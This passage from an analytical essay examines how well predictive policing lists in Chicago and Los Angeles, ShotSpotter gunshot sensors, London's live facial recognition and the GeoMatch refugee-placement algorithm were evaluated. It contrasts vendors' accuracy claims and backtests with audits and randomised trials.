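The accuracy claim is plausible. About 7% of the people on the original list were shot or arrested for a shooting or murder within a year, while the developers reported 29% over 18 months for the top 400 people in a later version. But the number of people kept out of shootings is roughly n × p × e, where n is the number of people on the list, p is the share who would otherwise be involved in a shooting, and e is the share of those cases that the police response prevents. Version 5 raised p. The pilot had found no sign that e was above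 zero, and if e was zero, tripling p would prevent nothing. The department correctly pointed out that RAND had tested the police response and not the model, so the new model's accuracy is a weak answer to the study.

Its better argument was that the response had changed too. Police now made custom notifications in every district, together with community members and social services, and tracked them at weekly management meetings. A pilot in which most officers only made contact with people is not evidence that those visits failed.

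An old result is still informative if its cause remains. RAND had attributed its result to the lack of guidance about what to do with the names. The inspector general found much the same problem years later, so the change of version had evidently not fixed it. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and described a variable that the model no longer used. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's own data confirmed this for 16%.

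The department was responsible for testing version 5, because it claimed the tool worked, held the data and decided whom to visit. If developers could dismiss a bad result by replacing the tool, no evaluation would count against a developer that updates faster than researchers can publish. AI companies replace their models faster than Chicago's police replaced theirs.

The department could also have tested the effect of its visits by drawing lots to decide whom to visit first. The improvement in accuracy that it cited against the old study would have made a new one much easier, because a trial needs fewer people when more of them are likely to be involved in shootings. At the original list's rate of 7%, a trial needs about 2,050 people in each group to detect a 30% reduction in involvement with 80% power. At 29%, it needs about 380. Even if the rate were only 20% among the 1,400 people the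 superintendent had mentioned, about 610 in each group would be enough.

The department promised that RAND would evaluate its current work, and an extension of its federal grant was specifically for evaluating versions 5 and 6. The inspector general found that neither RAND nor the department ever evaluated versions 2 to 5. The scores were last updated in August 2016, the month of the press release, and did not change until January 2019. Since the model predicted involvement in shootings over the next 18 months, police spent almost a year using forecasts that had already expired.

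Version 6 replaced the frozen scores, but police never decided what to do with it either. Hollywood reports in a later slide presentation, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, that the department stopped work on it and had RAND evaluate its real-time crime centres instead. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. The inspector general's review did not estimate the programme's effect on violence, so the 2013 pilot remains the main evidence on that question.

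### Operation LASER in Los Angeles

A published study favoured Los Angeles's programme, Operation LASER, which began in the Newton division in September 2011. The programme combined patrols in gun-crime hot spots with a list of "chronic offenders". Analysts scored people by hand, giving five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a handgun arrest and a violent crime on record, and one point for each recent "quality" police contact. Patrols and special units targeted the highest scorers.

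The department designed the programme with a consultancy, Justice & Security Strategies, which also evaluated it. The firm received about $413,000 of the $900,000 in grant spending. Its study with the department, *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative* (Bureau of Justice Assistance), reported that police had arrested 70% of the identified offenders at least once by August 2012. Arrests measure police activity rather than violence, and people with such records are often arrested anyway. In Chicago, police arrested 60% of listed people within a year, which was not significantly more than in the comparison group.

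The study's main, stronger evidence was an interrupted time series of monthly crime from January 2006 to June 2012, with similar models for 18 other divisions. In Newton, violent crime fell by 5.4 offences a month beyond the earlier trend, and homicide and robbery also fell significantly. Gun crime, the programme's main target, did not fall significantly. The team called the results "strong evidence" that LASER had caused the reductions, because the other divisions had not seen them. According to a footnote, the models did find four similar declines elsewhere, which the team investigated and dismissed as statistical artefacts. The team may have been right, but it was judging a programme it had designed.

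The consultants' next study, *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (Uchida and Swatt, 2013), gives little support to the list itself. It separated the small reporting districts that had only the offender list from those that also had hot-spot work. Gun crime fell significantly only where both were in use. With the list alone it fell by 2%, which was not significant, according to *Individuals* in the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, a research database. The list might still have helped in the worst areas, but all of those also had extra patrols, so the study couldn't separate the list's effect from that of the patrols.

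By 2018 the department had extended LASER to 16 of its 21 divisions. In a summary written that January, the consultants still relied on Newton's first results and credited the programme with a 56% fall in homicides there, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Chicago's police had dismissed an unfavourable result on the grounds that their programme had since changed. LASER had changed at least as much, but Los Angeles kept citing its favourable early result.

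The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) shows how far practice had moved from the program's design. Of the eight divisions its staff visited, five chose some offenders on informal referrals from officers, two ignored the points system and two did nothing to follow up on the people they listed. Among people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violence. The Newton division provided only four offender bulletins for the review and said that none had gone to its officers.

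The records of patrol time were also unreliable. Three divisions had drawn hot-spot zones around police buildings, so cars parked there counted as patrols and may have accounted for up to a third of the hours logged across the city. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them in the same divisions. The inspector general concluded that it was difficult to judge LASER's effect on violent crime from such data.

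Better records would not have settled what to count as success, because LASER's stated aims varied. It originally aimed to remove offenders from the streets, which made an arrest a success, but later documents emphasised deterrence, which would make the same arrest a failure. The department ended the programme in April 2019. Its spokesman told reporters that it wanted to reassess the data, which he called "inconsistent", according to Government Technology.

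## Gunshot sensors and live facial recognition: alerts and arrests counted as success

SoundThinking, the company that bought HunchLab and hired Geolitica's engineers, is best known for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. About 170 American cities use it, according to *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), a review for the Manhattan Institute think tank. Its immediate job is simpler than predicting where crime will happen, since a gun has already been fired and officers only need to know where. Most studies find that officers reach the scene sooner with it. That doesn't establish whether shootings or deaths fall, a question the company and its customers have often answered with counts of alerts and of guns and victims found.

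### From a bang to an arrest

Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a shot that reaches one microphone half a second before another was about 170 metres closer to the first. That difference puts the gun somewhere along a curve, and the curves from several pairs of microphones cross near the gun's location. An algorithm picks out sounds that resemble gunfire. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and either dismisses the sound or sends an alert, usually within a minute of the shot. This takes judgement, and the Associated Press described a confidential company manual under which reviewers consider the cadence of the sound and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". The system can't reliably detect shots fired indoors, through a silencer or from very small-calibre guns.

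The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how police responded to ShotSpotter alerts. Analysts in a district's monitoring centre passed the alert to the city's dispatchers, who gave it the same priority as a gun crime in progress and sent officers. The officers searched for victims, witnesses and shell casings.

For alerts to reduce shootings, officers must find evidence that they would not have found after a 911 call, detectives must use it to solve a case that would otherwise have stayed open, and the arrest must prevent a later shooting. Saving a life takes fewer steps, but help must still arrive in time to save someone who would otherwise have died. Some cases drop out at every step, so thousands of alerts can produce a very small effect.

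### How the company gets to 97%

SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and that 0.5% of its alerts are false positives, sent when there was no gunfire. It paid the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics to audit these figures. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put accuracy at 97.63% in 2022 and false positives at 0.36%.

In this calculation, an alert counts as correct unless a police department reports a possible error, in which case SoundThinking reviews the incident and decides whether it made one. But officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether they missed a firework or a gunman who took his casings with him, so they have little to report. Edgeworth's analysts checked the company's data for consistency and recalculated the rates.

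To test for under-reporting, Edgeworth removed the customers that reported errors least often, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In an earlier version of the audit, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), the lowest figure from these checks is 96.65%. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few departments that rarely report errors. The check can't find errors that no department is able to recognise, because those are missing from everyone's reports.

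Counting unconfirmed alerts as correct can also hide missed shootings. Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts, police confirm 100 of them as shootings, and the sensors miss another 25 confirmed shootings. The system has missed 20% of the confirmed shootings, but if all 1,000 alerts count as correct, its accuracy is 1,000/1,025, or 97.6%. Something similar may have happened in Chicago, where an investigation by the South Side Weekly and Type Investigations (2024) found that ShotSpotter had missed about 20% of outdoor gunfire within its range. Some of those guns may have been too small or too quiet for the sensors. SoundThinking's spokesperson did not offer an explanation.

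Researchers can measure directly how many gunshots the sensors miss by firing guns at known times and places. In the tests that VerBruggen cites, the share of shots detected ranged from 70% in St. Louis to over 99% in Charleston. Measuring false alarms would require setting off fireworks without telling the reviewers.

New York's contract pays no attention to false alarms at all. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* gives the formula behind the company's 90% target:

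performance = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company behind ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90% (270/300). The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* calls this a significant incentive to over-report, though that doesn't prove that reviewers act on it. Mares, Murphy and Maier, in *FY21*, an evaluation of ShotSpotter's expansion in St. Louis, concluded that the system was more likely to miss muffled gunfire there than to raise a false alarm. Two of the three work for the city's police.

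### What officers found when they arrived

Chicago's police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. They recorded an outcome for 41,830 and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The inspector general's staff included thousands of alerts tagged as duplicates in the count, so the share of separate incidents with evidence was probably somewhat higher.

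The other 90% of alerts are not necessarily false alarms, though critics sometimes treat them that way. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* rightly objects that witnesses leave, gunmen pick up their casings and officers don't always have time to search. The company goes too far when it argues that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, since the dispute is about whether the alerts are correct. An independent panel could check the alerts by listening to a random sample of the recordings, mixed with known gunshots and known fireworks.

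New York police responded to 940 gunshot-sensor alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classed 47 as unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the remaining 771. The share that really was gunfire could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%. Even the 5% classed as unfounded is about 14 times the false-positive rate in Edgeworth's audit, though the New York figures cover only one month in one city.

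It is fairer to judge the sensors against how often 911 calls about gunfire turn out to be unfounded. Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, reports in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that police in Kansas City were about 15% more likely to class reports of gunfire as unfounded in the area with sensors than in similar areas without them. That is a real drawback, but the difference is much smaller than a 90% failure rate suggests.

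The New York auditors also estimated that officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm. VerBruggen points out that this is about a minute for each of the city's 34,000 officers. The police department's claims about speed were a bigger problem. Public data suggested that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts five minutes faster than 911 calls, but the 911 category included robberies, burglaries and other emergencies. The gap was 1 minute 38 seconds when ShotSpotter alerts were compared only with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire.

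### Faster officers, more guns, no measurable fall in shootings

With a federal grant, Piza and his colleagues compared areas of Chicago and Kansas City that had ShotSpotter sensors with synthetic controls, weighted mixtures of areas without them. After ShotSpotter alerts, officers stopped closer to the reported gunfire than they did after 911 calls, and they recovered more guns. In Kansas City, where the data allowed the comparison, alerts typically came 93 seconds before the first 911 call. But the team found no effect in either city on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or the share of gun crimes that police solved. Calls about gunfire did fall in Kansas City, which could mean that there was less gunfire or that residents had stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert police.

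"No effect" is a firmer conclusion for Chicago than for Kansas City. The Kansas City estimates range from a 23% fall to a 30% rise in fatal shootings, and from a 26% fall to a 15% rise in non-fatal ones, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. VerBruggen reports that the Chicago interval was between 0.7 fewer and 2.5 more fatal shootings per covered district over the whole period, which makes a substantial benefit much less plausible there.

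This may be partly because the extra evidence came from shootings in which no one was hit. A separate analysis of individual shootings in Kansas City found no significant increase in recovered evidence when a bullet had hit someone. In St. Louis, Mares and colleagues found that ShotSpotter led police to large numbers of casings without a proportional rise in gun arrests.

Police data from Chicago show a similar pattern. About a quarter of the 33,000 alerts between January and September 2024 came with a 911 call. But there was also a call in 152 of the 160 cases where officers gave first aid to a gunshot victim after an alert, and in about 400 of the 500 cases with an arrest. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* found that residents of Durham, North Carolina, had called 911 in 50 of 52 serious incidents, while ShotSpotter had produced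 alerts for 26. The sensors detect a lot of gunfire that nobody reports, but people usually call 911 when someone has been shot.

By SoundThinking's count, nobody called 911 about 809 of the 1,131 scenes in Chicago where ShotSpotter led police to a gunshot victim over 17 months in 2020 and 2021. That is 72%, against 5% in the police data for 2024. Calling habits can't have changed that much in three years, so the two analyses probably matched calls to alerts differently. The company also divided a cost of $11 million by the 1,131 scenes and got $3,225 per scene, but the correct answer is about $9,700.

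Some studies have found falls in violence. Mares and a colleague estimated that assaults and homicides fell by 24% in the part of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that the sensors covered. Mares's earlier study of St. Louis found no significant reduction in violent crime, and his team called the newest results there "promising but not conclusive" after about six months of data. Departments use the alerts very differently, and some have far more detectives and better ballistics laboratories than others, so the effect may well vary between cities.

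### Eighty-five lives a year

SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) calls reducing gun violence the "wrong expectation". In its reply to New York's comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that an evaluation should ask whether police learn of gunfire in real time, respond quickly and save lives. The first two are outputs, but survival is an outcome, arguably the most important one, and Piza's null results on shootings and solved cases don't establish whether the sensors help save lives.

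The company's best evidence is the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), an op-ed with public code. The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without sensors, where neighbourhoods should be similar. After ShotSpotter went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the covered side. The overall rate was 17%. The covered districts had 2,124 shootings in 2023, so a difference of 4 percentage points across all of them would be about 85 deaths.

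The Chicago Tribune's *Chicago must keep ShotSpotter. The data leaves no doubt* (2024) treated it as settled that ShotSpotter saves lives. The researchers had put the chance that it does at roughly 3 in 4, well short of the usual 95% standard. If this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25, the 95% interval runs from around 230 lives saved a year to 60 lost.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Piza's. Across 14 districts, his interval allows for at most about ten fewer fatal shootings in total, and a reduction of 85 a year would have been hard to miss. Both could be right if the benefit appeared only after 2019, when his Chicago data end, or if something else pushed shootings up in the covered districts. The estimate also fits poorly with SoundThinking's own count. *Gunshot Detection Technology* lists 400 victims found and given aid in Chicago over five years, or 80 a year. The sensors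 could have saved 85 a year only if nearly all of those victims would otherwise have died, or if faster ambulances saved many others.

The boundary comparison has weaknesses of its own. The Crime Lab helped set up the monitoring centres that handled Chicago's alerts. The first centres opened in 2017, when the large rollout of sensors began, so some of the apparent benefit could come from the centres. The fatality rate can also fall without any lives being saved. If sensors lead police to wounded people who would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the same number of deaths is divided by more recorded victims. This probably can't explain the whole difference, because lowering the rate from 17% to 13% this way would take 31 newly discovered victims for every 100 already known.

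Evidence from other cities doesn't settle whether ShotSpotter saves lives. In a study in Camden, New Jersey, police reached gunshot victims in 3.7 minutes with ShotSpotter and 5.4 minutes without it. Piza describes the study as finding no effect on mortality, while VerBruggen writes that it could not measure one. In Kansas City, the share of shootings that were fatal did not change relative to the comparison area.

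### After Chicago switched the sensors off

Chicago ended the service in September 2024, which created a natural test. If the Crime Lab was right, the share of gunshot victims who die should have risen by about 4 percentage points in the districts that lost their sensors, relative to neighbouring districts. Even a simple comparison needs roughly 1,250 shootings in each group to detect a change from 13% to 17%, so a study restricted to streets near the boundaries would need years of data.

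The most prominent analysis since the shutdown is *Chicago After Shotspotter*, by the UChicago Justice Project, which is separate from the Crime Lab. It found that in the police beats that had lost their sensors, homicides fell by 32% and violent crime by 11% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Crime was also falling more generally. Ludwig and Hill (2026) report that homicides fell by 29% across Chicago in 2025 and think that national trends are the likely cause. The figures count against predictions that violence would surge, but there could still have been fewer deaths with the sensors on. SoundThinking's *Chicago’s Recent Crime Trends* makes the same objection, which applies equally to the company's totals of victims found and lives saved.

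The project's claim about response times is more interesting because it includes a comparison. In the six months after the shutdown, officers reached the most urgent calls, excluding gunfire, 4.2 minutes faster in beats that had lost sensors and about 2 minutes faster elsewhere. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objected that this compared summer with winter, and predicted that a year-on-year comparison would show almost nothing. The year-on-year figures on the project's website show response times improving by 2.36 minutes in former ShotSpotter beats and by 1.10 in the others, which narrows the gap to about a minute and a quarter. The company's other objections still stand, since the two sets of beats are very different and the project reports no margin of error.

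In a stronger study, Topper and Ferrazares (2023) reached a similar conclusion by using the fact that Chicago's districts got ShotSpotter at different times between 2016 and 2022. They estimated that once a district had sensors, dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers to the most urgent 911 calls, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. The delays were worst when few officers were free. Some of the time saved for gunshot victims therefore probably came from delaying help to other people in danger, and an estimate of lives saved needs to account for those delays.

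Chicago may soon have another chance to test whether gunshot sensors save lives. Voters backed the technology's return in a November 2026 referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. On 18 November, the city council gave officials 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay, according to Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. Sensors can't be installed everywhere on one day, so the city could draw lots for which areas get them first. If it did so and used hospital data to record whether each gunshot victim survived, it could learn more about lives saved than it did in its years with ShotSpotter.

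### Live facial recognition in London

Arrests look more like success than alerts do. London's Metropolitan Police parks camera vans in busy streets, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist, mostly of wanted people. The force credited live facial recognition with more than 1,000 arrests between the start of 2024 and July 2025.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The software produced 42 matches that they could assess. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom eight, or 19% of the 42, were correctly matched to the watchlist. The force instead divided its errors by the number of people who had walked past the cameras, which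 gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

The software has since improved. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a newer version with volunteers in its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). At the recommended setting, the system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist and wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 faces. At those rates, scanning a crowd of 60,000 that included 20 wanted people would produce about 18 correct matches and 10 wrong ones. At looser settings, the system wrongly matched Black people more often than others.

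Neither the laboratory nor Fussey and Murray set out to measure crime, and the force's arrest total has no comparison group. To estimate how many arrests the cameras add, the force could randomly choose which lower-priority suspects to put on the watchlist, then compare how many it had arrested from each group after six months. To measure the cameras' effect on crime, it would have to randomise where the vans go.

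## Refugee placement: a simulated gain against a randomised trial

The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, built GeoMatch to send refugees where they are most likely to find work. In 2018 its developers estimated from a backtest that it could raise refugee employment in Switzerland from 15% to 26%. Switzerland was an unusually easy place to run a randomised trial of the tool because it already spreads most asylum seekers across its 26 cantons more or less at random. In September 2026 the developers published a trial of 2,000 cases. They found a real gain, but it was less than half as large on the measure closest to the one used in the backtest.

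### How GeoMatch picks a canton

The software places cases, each of which is a single person or a family. It has a separate statistical model for each canton, trained on the records of refugees who went there in the past. In the version that Switzerland tested, each model predicts what share of the next three years a new arrival would spend in work. The models use only the person's age, gender, marital status, nationality, native language, case size and date of arrival. The software then averages the predictions for the adults in a case to get one number per canton.

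Swiss rules give each canton a share of refugees roughly in proportion to its population, from 17.9% for Zurich to 0.2% for Appenzell Innerrhoden, so the algorithm can't send everyone to the canton where their predicted employment rate is highest. Instead it looks for the set of placements with the highest average rate. In an invented example, Geneva and Zurich have one place each. A French speaker has a predicted employment rate of 30% in Geneva and 10% in Zurich, and a Turkish speaker has 25% and 20%. Sending the French speaker to Geneva and the Turkish speaker to Zurich gives an average of 25%, while the reverse gives 17.5%. The algorithm would therefore send the Turkish speaker to Zurich, even though his own predicted rate is higher in Geneva.

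The gain arises only because the effect of living in a given canton varies from person to person. If Geneva raised everyone's chances by the same 10 points, both arrangements would give the same average.

Cases arrive one at a time, so the software also simulates likely later arrivals to help keep scarce places for them. A placement officer then accepts the recommended canton or chooses another.

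### From 15% to 26%

In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (January 2018), Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues trained an early version of the software on refugees who reached Switzerland between 1999 and 2012. They tested it on 888 who arrived in 2013 and could have gone to any canton. Of these, 15% had a job at the end of their third calendar year. The software then reassigned them in a simulation, giving each canton as many cases as it had actually received. The model's predicted employment rate for the new placements averaged 26%. The paper says that the algorithm should ideally be tested in a randomised trial.

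Descriptions of the algorithm often left out this caveat. The Immigration Policy Lab (2018) included it when announcing the Swiss pilot, writing that the algorithm "could have" raised employment to 26% according to tests on historical data. A later article by the lab also explained the backtest, but called the gains "striking", put them at 73%, and quoted co-developer Jens Hainmueller on "dramatic improvements at almost no cost". A summary printed with Bansak and colleagues' abstract said that the algorithm "improved" refugees' employment prospects in Switzerland by about 75%. Migration Data Portal's *GeoMatch* listed a gain of 40% to 70% under "Results". The developers were partly responsible, since their own abstract said that the approach "led to gains" of that size. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* page, however, attributed the same range to simulations and noted that the Swiss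 outcomes were not ready to analyse.

### A model that grades its own choices

This kind of backtest tends to overstate the gain, because the same model chooses the placements and estimates their results. If a refugee has a 15% chance of finding work in every canton, and the model's predictions are typically off by 3 points, the highest of its 26 predictions will be about 21%. The backtest would then report a gain of 6 points, even though the choice of canton makes no difference. Statisticians call this error the winner's curse. Quotas reduce it, because not everyone can be placed in their top canton, but they don't remove it.

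Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how far this kind of backtest can overstate gains. They simulated refugees and 43 locations to resemble the American data in the 2018 paper, but had each location affect all refugees' chances of employment equally, so that reassigning people could not raise overall employment. They then trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and applied the 2018 method to 1,000 more. The estimated employment gain was around 60%, when the true gain was zero. The models predicted employment accurately and the simulated historical placements were random, so the usual checks would not have caught the error. This means that the 2018 backtest would probably have looked impressive whether or not GeoMatch worked, though, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that GeoMatch is ineffective.

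The developers replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). Their main alternative method estimates the gain from whether refugees actually found work, rather than from the model's predictions. It includes only refugees whom the resettlement agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. If a location receives 2% of refugees, each person included there counts 50 times, to represent the others whom the algorithm would have sent there.

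On the original American data, the 2018 method gives a gain of 13 points, this alternative gives 14, and two hybrid methods give 10 and 11. In newer data, the hybrids and the model again give similar gains, about 8.5 points, but the method without predictions gives 4.3, with an interval from a loss of 7 to a gain of 16. These results are decent evidence that the American gain is not as illusory as the simulated one, but the intervals are so wide that much of it could still be an artefact.

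The reply doesn't cover the Swiss backtest, and a similar check there would be even less precise. In the later trial, 8.5% of the control cases were placed by chance in the canton GeoMatch would have picked. At that rate, the check would use about 75 of the 888 refugees.

### How the trial kept the comparison fair

The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration ran the trial from January 2020 to June 2023. After an officer confirmed that a case was eligible and entered it into the software, the software randomly showed either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton picked without employment predictions. Officers checked eligibility before this random draw, so they couldn't steer promising families into one group.

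Officers couldn't tell GeoMatch's recommendations from the random ones, because both looked the same on the screen. Otherwise, they might have overruled the random ones more often, or GeoMatch's if they distrusted it. They followed about 97% of the recommendations in both groups. Refugees didn't know their group either, so they had no reason to search harder for work because an algorithm had matched them to a promising canton. Employers reported the jobs to a government register, so the outcome didn't depend on the researchers' judgement.

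Each group also had its own set of places, identical by canton and nationality group. With a shared set, GeoMatch could have taken the Geneva places that suit French speakers and left the control group with worse placements than usual. The trial would then have counted the control group's loss as the tool's gain, much as a patrol trial counts burglaries that move to unpatrolled streets as burglaries prevented. GeoMatch could also have improved its results just by sending its refugees to cantons with more jobs, which a national programme can't do because some refugees have to go to the other cantons. The two groups' shares in any canton ultimately differed by no more than 0.8 percentage points.

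The separate quotas left the algorithm with only about half of the cases and places, and it finds fewer good matches in a smaller pool.

### What the trial found

The registered main outcome was the share of months that the adults in a case spent in work over three years. It was 22.3% in the control group, and Bansak and colleagues estimate that GeoMatch raised it by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 4.33. That is a relative gain of about 10%, or roughly three and a half extra weeks of work per adult over three years.

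This result is only just statistically significant. Judging by the width of the interval, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 3 points, and only about an even chance of detecting one of 2.2. When a trial with so little power reaches significance, its estimate tends to be somewhat too high. Counting individuals instead of cases gives a gain of 1.95 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 4.01, which includes zero. This doesn't overturn the result, because the team had registered the analysis by case, but it shows how close the result is to the threshold for significance. However, six ways of adjusting the main estimate all gave between 2.2 and 2.4 points, and every interval excluded zero.

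The gain grew over time. The groups hardly differed in the first year, when refugees in Switzerland rarely work anyway. In the 36th month, at least one adult had a job in 47.7% of control cases, and GeoMatch raised this by 5.2 percentage points (1.1 to 9.2). The plan had not specified this measure, but it is a natural one and uses the same employment records as the main outcome.

For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the main outcome rose by 3.9 points (1.1 to 6.7), or about 17%, while the effect in the earlier cohorts was close to zero. The researchers think that models trained before the pandemic misjudged which cantons would suit people during it. They had warned of this in their plan, which did not include a comparison of the cohorts. The difference between the two periods has a p-value of 0.039 with their adjustments and 0.070 without them.

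The 36-month figures fit this explanation less well. The gain was 5.5 points for the later cohorts and 5.2 for everyone, which implies about 4.7 for those placed in 2020 and 2021. If the models had picked the wrong cantons for those people, they should not have gained that much three years later. Perhaps the cantons were right, but the restaurants and hotels where many refugees find their first jobs weren't hiring yet. The difference between cohorts could also be partly luck, so the estimate for all 2,000 cases is safer to quote.

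Even a small gain can be worth having if the tool is cheap. The researchers estimate that an extra month of employment is worth 1,950 Swiss francs to the government, through lower support payments and higher taxes and contributions. They put the running cost at 50 francs per adult, excluding development, and the net benefit at about 1,300 francs per adult. This savings estimate is better than most because the effect was measured in a trial. But it relies on the individual-level estimate of that effect, and the interval around that estimate implies anything from a loss of about 120 francs to a gain of nearly 2,800. The saving also applies only to refugees whom the government is free to place anywhere, about a third of the adults it allocates under its fast-track procedure.

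### Eleven points predicted, 4.6 found

The 2018 backtest measured whether each refugee had a job in the third year, so the most comparable trial result is individual employment in the 36th month. This rose by 4.6 points from 44.8%, with an interval of 0.8 to 8.5 points. The estimated gain is 42% of the predicted 11 points, and the top of the interval is below the prediction.

In relative terms the gain shrank much more, from 73% to about 10%, mostly because the baseline was three times as high. The refugees in the trial came from a different decade and found work much more often. An 11-point gain is 73% of a 15% baseline but only 25% of a 44.8% baseline, so only the fall from 25% to 10% reflects a smaller effect. Applying the advertised 73% to the trial's refugees would have predicted that 78% would be in work after three years. Percentage points are a safer way to report such a prediction,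 although they may not carry over to a new group either.

The effect in points may have been smaller because the simulation was wrong about the policy it simulated, or because Switzerland tested a weaker policy. The weaker policy is certainly part of the reason. The backtest had no nationality quotas, so it could send large numbers of French-speaking Africans to French-speaking cantons. It also assigned a whole year's arrivals at once, whereas the trial had to place people as they came, with fewer predictors and half the pool.

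To check for simulation error, the researchers asked what the deployed models had predicted for the placements officers actually made. For the 2022 and 2023 cohorts, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points on the main outcome, and the trial found 3.9. Tighter constraints may therefore explain most of the gap between the backtest and the trial. This check is weaker than it looks, because the interval around the 3.9 runs from about a third of the prediction to more than double it, and the models also predicted a gain for the earlier cohorts, where the trial found almost none. The winner's curse also gets worse as the algorithm has more freedom to choose, so the unconstrained backtest had more room for error than the constrained tool. Rerunning the 2018 backtest with the trial's quotas and predictors would be a cleaner test. If the 11-point gain fell to 4 or 5, the constraints would be enough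 to explain the gap.

The registered plan described any gain in the trial as a lower bound on what a less constrained version might achieve, which is only partly fair. A full roll-out would not have to split the places in half and might not coincide with a pandemic. But the cantonal shares and nationality quotas are Swiss rules, and the register still doesn't record education or work experience. Unless the government changes these things, it should expect a result closer to the trial's than to the backtest's.

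### The developers as evaluators

Kirk Bansak and Hainmueller developed GeoMatch's core algorithm and helped to lead the trial. They analysed the data with a third colleague, and Hainmueller wrote the first draft of the paper. The team took no money from the Swiss government and declared no competing interests. But the same foundations paid for both the tool and its evaluation, and the lab is offering GeoMatch to other governments, so a null result would have been awkward.

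The researchers registered their plan on 9 March 2023, more than three years after the trial began. Registering a plan this late would normally be a bad sign, but they had not yet received the employment data. They had also already agreed the target of 2,000 cases with the Swiss authority, so they couldn't stop the trial when the results looked best.

Much of the trial's credibility comes from its design, which left the developers little influence over it once it was running. They could still choose what to emphasise, and they concluded in their paper that GeoMatch raised employment by "10–20%". The upper half of that range depends on the unregistered comparison of cohorts. Outside researchers can apply to the Swiss authority for the data, and a reanalysis would cost far less than another trial.

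### The Dutch version

The Dutch reception agency, COA, began work on its own version of GeoMatch in 2021. Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, examined 35 documents that they and journalists at Follow the Money obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The agency aimed to raise employment within the first year by 4 percentage points, a third above the baseline. The lab projected savings of €5.3 million a year. Both figures are forecasts. The documents show what the agency wanted the tool to do, but they can't show whether it works.

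The Dutch version counts a placement as a success if a refugee has any job in any of the first 12 months, even for a single day. Alajak and colleagues rightly object that this is a poor measure of lasting integration. The Swiss version was optimised for months in work, so the Swiss result doesn't validate the Dutch tool. In the Swiss trial, GeoMatch raised the share of cases in which someone held one job for at least six months by 5.6 points. The share in which anyone had ever worked rose by 2.3 points, which was not significant. A tool optimised for any job could easily do worse on lasting ones.

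They also criticise the software for fitting people to places, which may send refugees with weak prospects to regions where jobs are scarce. The Turkish speaker in the example above has this complaint. Whether he is worse off depends on where he would have gone otherwise, and under random placement that could also have been Zurich. The Swiss trial offers some reassurance, because the benefits did not all go to people who would have found work anyway. Among the later cohorts, 34.4% of GeoMatch cases had no work at all in three years, against 39.0% of control cases. But no trial can identify which individuals lost out. Only 16% of the adults in this one were women, so it also provides little evidence on the critics' concern that the Dutch tool neglects women's prospects within families.

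Their evidence that the tool sorts people by demographics instead of skills is less convincing. It comes from charts that rank the predictors in each region's model, where age, marital status and country of origin matter far more than work experience. But age, for example, can rank high because young people find jobs more easily in every region, which would not affect where the software sends them.

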